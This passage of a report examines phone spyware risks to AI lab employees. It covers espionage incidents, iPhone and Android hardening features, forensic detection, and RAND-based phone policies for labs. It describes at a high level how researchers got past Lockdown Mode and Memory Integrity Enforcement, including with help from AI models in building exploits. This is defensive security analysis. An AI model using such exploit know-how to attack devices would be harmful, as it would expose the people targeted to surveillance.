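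Proofpoint did not name the targets, but described some of them as experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). None of the known targets worked at a lab, and the hackers didn't need to break into the Anthropic employee's accounts to impersonate that person. Labs are still somewhat exposed, because policy experts write to lab staff and a stolen mailbox would contain both sides of those conversations.

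In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The company also warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

### The recorder at OpenAI

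On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was plugged into the television's USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. The company reported it to the FBI. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

Much of the evidence comes from cameras and chatbot records. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes an FBI agent's affidavit, which says Alfozan asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools where the company met external partners. About six weeks later, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design an audio recorder with encrypted storage. Prosecutors have not charged her. After OpenAI found the device, it put a camera in the room, and the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Security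 staff also found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room.

Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting conversations under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) points out that the complaint doesn't explain what he planned to do with any recordings. Nobody could read the files on the memory card, so it is unknown whether the device recorded anything. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

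Suspicion that a foreign government was involved comes mostly from the arguments about bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a judge refused to release him in October. He later got out on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors were due to ask a judge on 3 December to send him back to jail, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. These contacts are a reason to think he might flee, but they are not evidence that anyone told him to plant the device.

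If the charge is true, somebody thought the conversations in that room were worth a serious risk of prison. The case involves no phone or spyware vendor, but with a phone implant, nobody would have had to enter the room or come back for the memory card.

### Why the silence is weak evidence

Hardly anyone checks phones for spyware. iVerify's 50,000 phones were a large sample for this kind of research but a tiny fraction of the iPhones in use. Even when an expert checks a phone, the evidence may be gone, as it was on some of the NICKNAME phones. An employee who gets a warning from Apple may also hesitate, as the exploit developer did, to hand over a full copy of a personal phone.

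Those who do find something have reasons to keep quiet. A lab that announced an infection would worry its customers and investors, and might reveal to the attacker what it had noticed. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023, but the public learned of it only in 2024, from a newspaper. Apple sends its warnings to the phone's owner, who doesn't have to tell an employer or the public.

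Suppose, for illustration, that each infection of a lab employee had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none would be public by now would be about 60 percent with ten infections and under 1 percent with a hundred. The lack of public cases is therefore a reason to doubt that spyware is widespread at AI labs, but it would be unsurprising if a few people had been infected. Infections at the same lab might also not be independent, since if one stayed secret the others might too, and that would make it more likely that even a hundred had stayed secret.

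There may have been few attacks on AI lab staff. Most Pegasus customers can't infect phones in the United States, and the known victims of such spyware are mainly critics, rivals and officials. Governments could choose different targets as AI becomes more important to them, and the public would probably be slow to find out.

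## Which protections stop phone spyware, and how is an infection found?

Phone owners can make their phones harder to infect with spyware such as Pegasus. Each protection in the table blocks only some stages of an attack, so they work best together.

| Protection | What it mainly blocks | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | Any stage that relies on a flaw the phone's maker has fixed | A few minutes, and sometimes a new bug |
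| Lockdown Mode (iPhone) | Delivery and the first flaw | Most message attachments don't arrive and some websites break |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement (iPhone) | Any stage that corrupts memory | None in daily use, but it requires an iPhone 17, an iPhone Air or a later model |
| Advanced Protection (Android) | Delivery, the first flaw and malicious apps | No apps from outside official stores, no 2G calls, some slower web pages |
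| GrapheneOS (modified Android) | Any stage that corrupts memory | Replacing the phone's operating system, and some banking apps refuse to run |
| WhatsApp's strict settings | Delivery through WhatsApp | No files from strangers and no link previews |
| Ad blocker | Delivery through advertisements | Some websites break |
| Daily restart | Nothing beforehand, but it removes many implants | A minute or two, and lost evidence |

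### Updates, restarts and ad blockers

Prompt updates would have protected people from the criminals who used Coruna and DarkSword, and can also help against governments. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms that a zero-click iMessage exploit put Pegasus on an activist's iPhone in December 2025 or January 2026. Citizen Lab believes Apple had blocked the exploit by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If so, the phone was probably at least eight months behind on updates. Customers have good reason to use an old exploit on an outdated phone, because losing it matters less if someone discovers it.

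Updates don't help against a zero-day until a fix is out, and a few flaws can't be fixed at all. *Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* (Gangwar, 2026) describes one in iPhones with A12 and A13 chips, such as the iPhone 11. It lets an attacker take control before iOS loads, and the only remedy is a newer phone. But the attacker has to send data through the phone's USB port as it starts up, so they need the phone in hand and can't exploit the flaw by sending a message.

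A nightly restart removes many implants, but too late to stop a kit like DarkSword, which can copy the data it targets within minutes. Restarting is more useful against an operator who wants to listen for weeks, because they would have to attack again every day and risk exposing the exploit each time.

An ad blocker can stop the phone from loading the kind of ad that Discover-Tech used to deliver spyware, though nobody seems to have published a test of how well this works. A blocker that works only in the browser doesn't block ads in other apps, which Discover-Tech also used, so the owner would need one that filters the whole phone's traffic. Turning off the phone's advertising identifier should also make the owner harder to pick out, although Discover-Tech could also pick people out by their internet addresses.

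### Has anyone broken Lockdown Mode?

Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachment, turns off some complex web technologies and stops the phone from automatically joining insecure Wi-Fi networks.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of spyware infecting an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. In March, Apple said it was not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on such a device. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's Security Lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) reports both statements and adds that Citizen Lab has confirmed at least two cases in which Lockdown Mode blocked an attack, one with Pegasus and one with Predator.

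Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) reports that, for a short time, phones in Lockdown Mode showed a warning whenever someone tried to attack them with PWNYOURHOME, an NSO zero-click exploit. NSO may later have found a way to avoid the warning, but Citizen Lab never saw the exploit succeed on a phone in Lockdown Mode.

This is a good record for a feature that came out in 2022. But probably only a small share of iPhone owners use Lockdown Mode, so there have been fewer chances for an attack to succeed, and a successful attack might have gone unnoticed.

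Lockdown Mode can also help against someone who has physical access to the phone. In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson during a leak investigation. Schneier's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* quotes a court record stating that the FBI's forensic team could not extract data from her iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode. The team may have tried other methods afterwards.

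On 3 November 2026 Calif, an international security team, published a video of an attack that got past Lockdown Mode on an iPhone 18 Pro. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) explains that the victim had to accept a malicious PDF through AirDrop, Apple's feature for sharing files with nearby devices. The attack also survived an update to iOS 27.2, because it relied on a flaw in something the update did not change. It is unclear whether the attack would work on a phone that already had iOS 27.2.

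The AirDrop step makes this attack hard to use on a stranger. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts, and the option to accept them from everyone turns itself off after ten minutes. But in Lockdown Mode, PDFs from the Safari browser open in the same app, so an attacker might be able to use a website instead.

Stefan Esser, a member of Calif, calls statements like Apple's mostly marketing. He says Lockdown Mode can't prevent attacks, but it can turn off features and make a zero-click attack require a click. That still greatly helps people who are careful about what they open. The demonstration doesn't show that any spyware vendor has done the same, but vendors have far more money than a small research team, so some may be able to.

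### How memory tagging works

Lockdown Mode limits what reaches the phone, while Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) makes flaws harder to exploit once something has reached it. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a mixture of hardware and software that protects the kernel and more than 70 other programs on the phone. It is always on, and its most important part is memory tagging:

1. A program asks for a piece of memory. The phone labels that piece with a secret tag and puts the same tag on the pointer, the address that the program will use to find it.
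2. Whenever the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags.
3. If they match, the program carries on. If they don't, the processor blocks the access and the phone can stop the program.
4. When the program has finished with the memory, the phone gives it a new tag before reusing it, so old pointers no longer match.

Neighbouring pieces of memory have different tags, so tagging would probably have stopped the overflow in FORCEDENTRY before NSO's virtual computer ran. The fourth step deals with programs that use memory after releasing it, the type of flaw iVerify suspected in the disputed NICKNAME attack.

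Checking tags takes time, so Apple uses them mainly for small pieces of memory and protects larger ones by keeping different types of data apart. Apple also had to stop attackers from working out the secret tags by measuring tiny differences in processor timing.

Apple's own hackers attacked the design from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild exploit chains from real iPhone attacks to work on phones with MIE. MIE stopped all six of the chains charted in Apple's article. Normally an attacker can replace a blocked memory flaw with another, but Apple's team couldn't repair any of the chains this way. Some flaws can still be exploited, such as one that lets a program overwrite data inside a single piece of memory, where the tag is the same throughout. Apple considers these flaws very rare and seldom sufficient for a full attack.

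The test is impressive, but Apple ran it on its own product and chose which chains to publish. A little outside support comes from Elcomsoft, which makes tools for copying data from phones. Its *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's extraction software works on older Apple chips but fails on those with MIE.

Outside researchers have since got past MIE several times. In May 2026 Calif announced the first public exploit to take over the kernel of a Mac with MIE. Calif researcher Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and build the exploit. The attack starts from an ordinary user account, so a spy would first need another way to get onto the Mac.

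In October, Calif showed a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. A jailbreak removes Apple's limits on what a phone can run, and this one survived restarts. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that Apple released an update in response to a jailbreak that bypassed MIE. The November attack also got past MIE. The app that displayed the malicious PDF has MIE only in Lockdown Mode, according to Esser, so an ordinary user would have had neither protection in that app.

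MIE has probably made attacks more expensive but not impossible, which was Apple's stated aim. AI may reduce the extra cost. Calif reportedly has access to an unreleased OpenAI hacking model and says it can use the model to build zero-click and one-click attacks within hours. MIE also doesn't help against attacks that never corrupt memory, such as the second half of FORCEDENTRY.

### Android and WhatsApp

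Android's nearest equivalent to Lockdown Mode is Advanced Protection. According to Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026), it turns on memory tagging where the hardware supports it, blocks apps from outside official stores, and disables 2G, an old phone network standard with weak security. It also turns off an often-exploited browser feature that speeds up web pages by converting their code as they load. To protect a phone that somebody has taken, it blocks new USB connections while the screen is locked and restarts the phone after three days without an unlock.

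Unlike Lockdown Mode, it has no public record of stopping attacks. Its memory tagging may also be weaker than Apple's. Apple points to published research in which attackers recovered the secret tags on Google's Pixel phones. Apple is a competitor, but outside researchers did the work.

GrapheneOS is a free, modified version of Android, mainly for Pixel phones, with extra defences against memory corruption. Amnesty International mentions it alongside Lockdown Mode and Advanced Protection as an example of progress against sophisticated attacks. There seems to be no public count of the spyware attacks it has blocked, so the argument for it is based mostly on its design.

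WhatsApp added Strict Account Settings in January 2026. Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) describes them as an extreme protection for the few people who may face sophisticated attacks. With the settings on, WhatsApp blocks files and pictures from people who aren't in the user's contacts and silences their calls. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp launches strict account settings to block cyberattacks*, WhatsApp also stops showing link previews and limits who can add the user to a group. WhatsApp has also moved some of its code for photos, videos and messages to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. This protects all users without any downside for them.

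The strict settings should stop a malicious picture from a stranger, but not one sent from a friend's hijacked account. They are also less useful against links. In the 2026 attacks that WhatsApp blames on NSO, the links opened outside the app, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The phone then depends on its browser's defences.

### Warnings from Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Most targets first learn of an attack from a company. Since 2021, Apple has sent threat notifications to users in more than 150 countries. It relies on its own investigations and doesn't disclose what triggers a notification, because that information could help spyware vendors avoid detection. Apple calls the notifications "high-confidence alerts" but admits that it can never be certain.

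A notification means that Apple thinks somebody targeted the person, not that the attack worked. By early September 2026, Citizen Lab had confirmed Pegasus on the phone of one of the notified Serbians and was still examining other cases. It advises presuming that a notified phone is infected.

Attackers can also use fake warnings for phishing. A real notification from Apple never asks the user to open a link, install anything or give a password. To check a warning, the user can type account.apple.com into a browser and sign in. A real notification also appears at the top of that page.

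### How investigators examine a phone

After a warning, an investigator looks for traces of spyware in the phone's logs, system files and backups. They might find the name of a program seen in an earlier spyware case, a connection to a known spyware server, or a suspicious crash just before files disappeared. The investigator then compares the dates of these traces with events in the owner's life, such as a trip or a sensitive meeting, and may ask another group to check the result.

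The Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program from Amnesty International, automates part of this. The investigator copies data from the phone to a computer and downloads public lists of known spyware traces. The program arranges the phone's records on a timeline and marks anything that matches the lists. It can't flag spyware whose traces nobody has published, so a person still has to read the timeline.

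Android phones used to give investigators little evidence, because the ordinary logs are meant for debugging and last only minutes or hours before the phone overwrites them. In May 2026 Google added Intrusion Logging to Advanced Protection, with Amnesty International as a design partner. The feature records which programs start, which internet addresses each app looks up, and when the phone is unlocked or an app is installed. The phone encrypts these records with the user's key and uploads them about once a day. Google keeps them for 12 months but can't read them.

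Logs help most with attacks that are too brief for the owner to notice. In a one-click attack, the browser may visit a malicious site for an instant before it shows a harmless page. The log can still record the visit, and an investigator can match it to a known spyware server months later.

Two iVerify researchers tested the feature on a Pixel 10 Pro. Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot, in *Android Intrusion Logs*, report that their collections held between about 93,000 and nearly 600,000 events, the largest from just over three weeks. They also found gaps:

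- Apps that encrypt their own address lookups, such as Chrome, leave few of them in the log.
- The log doesn't record which Wi-Fi networks the phone joined, so it can't reveal a malicious one.
- The last 12 to 24 hours may be missing, because the phone hasn't uploaded them yet.
- The log starts only when the user turns it on, so it is no help with an earlier attack.

In May 2026 it also worked only on Pixel phones with Android 16 or later. An implant that controls the whole phone could presumably interfere with records before the phone uploads them, though removing records already uploaded should be harder.

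Commercial scanners are easier to use than a forensic examination but can inspect less of the phone. Access Now explains that they run under the same restrictions as other apps, so they may not be able to check the places where spyware hides. The leading spyware vendors also test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. A scanner can still catch known spyware or remind people to install updates, but the company behind it gets a detailed picture of the user's life, so the user needs to trust that company.

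### Why a clean result proves little

An examination can miss an infection because the implant is new, the implant deleted its traces, or the phone has overwritten them. Investigators often receive a phone months after an attack. Good investigators therefore rarely say that a phone is safe.

Suppose an examination finds 40 percent of real infections and never raises a false alarm, and that half of all notified phones are infected. A clean result then lowers the chance that a phone was infected only from 50 percent to about 38 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, but the calculation shows why one clean result should give a notified person little reassurance. A positive result is much stronger evidence, especially if a second laboratory agrees.

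Restarting or updating a phone can make this problem worse, because either may remove the evidence of an implant along with the implant itself. Most people should update anyway, because preventing an infection matters more than being able to prove one. Daily restarts are a harder choice for someone who expects to be attacked, since they limit how long an implant can listen but leave investigators less evidence. On a recent Pixel, Intrusion Logging reduces this conflict by keeping a copy of the records elsewhere.

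### What to do after a notification

Published advice differs on what to do first. Access Now puts updating the phone first in one list, while iVerify warns that updates and restarts can destroy evidence and recommends getting expert help before either. The steps below follow iVerify on this point because the person can switch to another phone instead of repairing the old one.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Check on another device that the notification is real. Don't restart, update or erase the phone. Make a backup as soon as possible, because the phone overwrites old records for as long as it stays on. Keep it away from sensitive conversations in the meantime, since an implant could be using the microphone.
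2. **Contact a specialist from another device.** An attacker who can read the phone would see a call for help and might remove the implant. Access Now runs a 24-hour helpline for activists, journalists and other members of civil society, and Citizen Lab also limits its help to these groups. An employee of an AI company would usually need a commercial specialist. The specialist may want crash records and other diagnostic files as well as the backup, so it is best to ask before turning the phone off.
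3. **Replace the phone.** In Citizen Lab's *STEPS TO BE SAFER AFTER A POSSIBLE TARGETING*, written for people who received a WhatsApp warning, the researchers say they don't know whether the spyware can survive a factory reset on every phone. A reset would also probably destroy evidence. They recommend storing the old phone, switched off, in a safe place. The new one should have the latest updates and, if it is an iPhone, Lockdown Mode.
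4. **Revoke sessions and keys.** Sign out of every account on every device, then change the passwords from the new phone. A new password alone may not end a stolen session. Replace any keys that the old phone held for logging in to servers or approving logins. Doing this on the old phone would risk giving the attacker the new passwords too.
5. **Warn the people close to you.** Citizen Lab recommends that relatives and collaborators of notified people have their phones checked as well. They may have been targets themselves, and the attacker may have read their side of every conversation on the infected phone.

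## What should an AI lab do about its staff's personal phones?

An AI lab can advise its staff to update their phones and turn on Lockdown Mode, but it doesn't own those phones and usually can't demand to examine them. An American employer would normally need the owner's permission, and European data protection regulators doubt that employees can give permission freely, because it is hard to say no to an employer. The lab also can't keep phones out of every conversation, since colleagues talk about work at lunch, in taxis and at home.

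An AI lab can keep its most valuable work off personal phones, keep phones out of its most sensitive meetings, and make sure that an employee who gets a spyware warning has somebody to tell.

### What device management can see

Companies control phones with mobile device management, software that sets and checks a phone's settings remotely. On a phone the lab owns, the software can require a passcode and encryption, install updates, list the apps and erase the phone if it's lost. For personal phones, Apple and Google offer a narrower version that keeps work apps and data separate from the owner's. The lab can check the operating system version and delete the work data, but it can't see private messages, photos or apps.

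Neither version reliably detects an implant. The management software gets its information from the phone's operating system, so an implant that controls the operating system could make an infected phone look normal. The implant could also read both work and private data. Keeping the two apart therefore protects the employee's privacy from the lab much better than it protects the lab's data from an attacker.

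Device management is most useful for enforcing updates. A lab can block a phone from opening work email until it has the latest fixes, which would help against kits like Coruna and DarkSword. Some owners may remove work email instead of updating, but that also leaves less on the phone to steal.

### RAND's phone rules, level by level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues spread their phone rules over several of their five security levels. Each level includes the rules of the levels below it.

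| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main rules that affect phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Management software on every phone that opens research systems; no sensitive insights in text messages, personal email or unmanaged chat apps |
| 3 | Criminal groups, insiders and industrial spies | No personal devices for AI research; no work email on phones, or only in a locked-down app |
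| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardened settings, such as Lockdown Mode, on phones used for research work; no outside devices in secure research areas; no insights in any mobile messaging app; approval for foreign travel |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No discussion of insights outside approved secure places; tighter travel restrictions |

The level 3 email rule is aimed particularly at iPhones. A lab can ban mobile email or replace the phone's built-in email app with an approved third-party one. Staff should also log out of work email when they aren't using it, which gives an implant less time to read the mailbox.

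At level 4, staff leave personal phones, laptops, watches and USB drives in secure storage before entering a sensitive area, and the lab screens people at the door. Staff can still bring in lab-managed devices, which also have microphones, so a lab that adopts this rule should ban its own phones from the most sensitive meetings too.

The level 4 ban on messaging apps includes encrypted ones, which makes sense because encryption doesn't stop an implant. The lab is supposed to enforce the ban partly by monitoring, which it can do on a work phone but not in the private part of a personal one.

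Level 4 also includes much bigger changes, such as research systems with no internet connection and limits on remote work. A lab may want the Level 4 phone rules long before it is ready for those changes, because small governments can buy phone spyware too. RAND presents its levels as a rough guide, not a checklist, so a lab can adopt the phone rules early and apply them only to the people who need them.

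### A graded programme

The table sorts staff into three groups, and each group also gets the measures for the groups listed above it. In a lab of 3,000 people, perhaps 300 would have sensitive access and 30 would be at high risk. The high-risk group might include senior executives, the leaders of the largest training projects, key security staff and some of their assistants.

| Group | Measure | Benefit | Cost | Weak point |
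|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Hardware security keys | A hacked phone can't approve a login | Two keys each, and help for people who lose them | Useless if the lab still accepts phone approval as a backup |
| All staff | No research in personal chat or email | Less on the phone to steal | Slower, less convenient conversations | The lab can't check |
| All staff | No-blame reporting of spyware warnings | The lab hears about attacks it can't detect | Replacement phones and a specialist on call | Depends on trust |
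| Sensitive access | Separate work phone | Work stays off the personal phone | About $1,000 each, plus service | It has a microphone too |
| Sensitive access | Phone-free meetings | No phone can record them | Lockers and missed calls | People keep talking in the corridor |
| Sensitive access | Travel phone | Little to steal on a trip | Setting up and erasing phones | People log in to their usual accounts |
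| High risk | Lockdown Mode on the work phone | Blocks many ways of delivering spyware | Missing attachments, broken websites | Researchers have got past it |
| High risk | Voluntary forensic checks | May find an infection nobody suspected | Specialists' fees and some loss of privacy | Misses many infections |
| High risk | Help for families | Makes relatives' phones harder to use against staff | Staff time, and some new phones | Relatives can refuse |

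**Separate work phones** solve much of the ownership problem, because the lab can update, inspect or replace its own phone without looking at anyone's private life. For devices used in the most sensitive work, RAND's level 3 includes occasional inspections of the firmware and internal parts, which no employee would want done to a personal phone. A work phone is also easier to hide from attackers if its number never appears in email signatures or on conference forms. The lab should install its management software before anyone turns on Lockdown Mode, because an iPhone can't join a management system while that mode is on.

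**Phone-free meetings** are worth the trouble only for a few subjects, such as plans for the next training run or security flaws the lab hasn't fixed. The ban should include watches and earbuds, and the lab should assume that the laptop showing the slides could also record the meeting. Somebody also has to check the room for hidden devices, since a phone ban wouldn't have stopped the recorder that OpenAI found behind a television in September. That recorder was a small circuit board with its own Wi-Fi, so the scans for unknown wireless devices that RAND recommends at level 4 might have found it if the Wi-Fi was on.

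**Travel phones** contain only what the trip requires, and the lab erases or replaces them afterwards. They limit what an attacker can get from a border search, access to the phone in a hotel room, or an infection, though an infected phone can still record what the traveller says. An American number could give some protection abroad that a local SIM card would not, because NSO's limits on targets take account of the country code. Other vendors may have no such limits.

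**Forensic checks** on personal phones have to be voluntary, and many people will refuse because an investigator may need a full backup, including every message and photo. An outside specialist could reduce this problem by reporting to the employee first and telling the lab only whether it needs to act. The checks would still miss most infections. If 30 percent of staff volunteered and the checks found 40 percent of the infections on their phones, the lab would catch about 12 percent of all infected personal phones. The lab could check the work phones of everyone in the high-risk group.

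To **help families**, the lab could offer an hour with a technician who installs updates, replaces phones that no longer get them and explains how to recognise a fake login page. The lab could also pay for a specialist if a relative gets a spyware warning. It should not collect information about relatives' phones, because that would be intrusive and would give an attacker another list to steal.

**No-blame reporting** costs little and may reveal more than any software, since Apple sends its spyware warnings only to the phone's owner. An employee who gets one may worry about becoming a suspect, being taken off a project or losing a work visa. The lab can promise in writing that a warning won't affect anyone's pay, promotion or visa sponsorship. The promise should cover minor rule-breaking discovered in the process, such as research chats on a personal phone, but not deliberate leaks. The lab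 may still have to suspend some of the person's access while it replaces their keys. It should explain this in advance and treat everyone the same, or the suspension will look like a punishment.

### What labs are known to do

AI companies have been hiring people who know how spies work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

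Labs are also restricting parts of their offices. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported in November that OpenAI uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. The company told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk.

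None of these reports mentions phones. As of early December 2026, no leading AI lab appears to have published its rules on employees' personal phones or said whether it bans phones from any meetings. Anthropic's IPO filing warns about fake job applicants and pressure on staff, which are general personnel threats. The lack of published rules is only weak evidence that labs have none, because publishing them would help attackers plan around them.

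A second Financial Times report gives a rough idea of the labs' overall security. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that they were below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

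If the ratings are right, neither company has reached the security level at which RAND would keep personal phones out of sensitive areas. But the ratings are for model weights, and a lab can choose a different level for its ideas, so either company could already ban phones from some meetings.

### Would this become surveillance of staff?

Employees have good reason to object to an employer's software on their own phones. It may collect little today, but the employer could later have it collect more, and few people read the settings closely enough to notice. Separate work phones avoid most of this problem, which is a good reason for the lab to pay for them.

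Anthropic's privacy notice for applicants and staff says the company generally uses their personal information for purposes that include maintaining safety and security. Such broad wording is common and is not evidence that Anthropic looks at anyone's phone. Staff would have more reason to trust a phone programme if the lab wrote down exactly what the software collects, who can see it and when the lab deletes it.

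Whistleblowers have more to lose from surveillance. RAND's level 4 includes a surveillance programme that compares building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings, and the content and timing of communications for staff who handle critical insights. An employee preparing a complaint to a regulator may look much like one preparing to sell secrets, because both may collect documents, meet outsiders and avoid the company's chat system.

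RAND also wants staff to be able to report security concerns without fear of reprisal, and puts this at level 2, well before the surveillance programme. Anthropic describes three routes for employees with safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But an anonymous channel is less reassuring if staff can reach it only from a device the lab monitors.

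A personal phone that the lab can't read is useful to staff who want to report their employer, and a lab that takes such reports seriously should leave it that way. The lab should also keep records from its phone programme away from managers who might be the subject of a complaint. But an insider can use the same private phone to pass on secrets. Keeping sensitive work off personal phones reduces what that insider can take, and the lab doesn't have to read anyone's messages to do it.

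### Does it slow research?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about security measures that reduce productivity and collaboration. They generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but differed on whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company.

The experts' backgrounds also influenced their views on physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were necessary or good value, while most of the experts from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. This disagreement is a reason for a lab to consult both groups before it decides about phones.

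Phone rules take up fairly little staff time if they apply to only a few meetings. Suppose 200 researchers each spent five minutes a day putting their phones in lockers and getting them back. The lab would lose nearly 17 hours of work a day, roughly the work of two full-time employees. If the same people had one phone-free meeting a week, the loss would be about a fifth of that. A permanent ban across a whole research floor would also affect parents who need to be reachable and engineers on call. The lab could give them a desk number that somebody always answers.

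The larger drawback is probably that people will share ideas less easily. Researchers may solve a problem faster in a casual evening chat than in a meeting the next day. If the approved chat app is slow or hard to reach from home, some will go back to their usual app without the lab knowing. A good work phone with a fast, approved app is likely to prevent more of this than a stricter written rule.

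### Is the money better spent on insider risk?

There is a strong case for spending more on guarding against human spies than on securing phones. RAND's experts were most concerned about this threat, and the clearest recent case at a lab needed no spyware. *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident* (Uren, 2026) puts the price of the board in the alleged recorder from that case at $13.90. One more Predator infection would have cost about €9,000. An employee with a badge can record a meeting for much less money if they aren't caught.

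Executives can also be manipulated in ways that phone security doesn't prevent. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommends teaching them to recognise manipulation and giving others a way to step in when the boss won't listen.

But spending on phone security takes little away from spending on insider threats. Work phones for 300 people would cost about $300,000, which is within the salary range for one counterintelligence specialist. Several phone measures also work against insiders. An employee can't secretly record a phone-free meeting on their own phone, a check of the room may find a hidden recorder, and a password stolen from a colleague is much less useful if the account also requires a hardware key.

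Forensic checks and help for families do little against insiders, so a lab with a small budget could offer them only to the high-risk group. It should probably buy the keys, the work phones and the lockers first, and spend most of the remaining money on insider risk.
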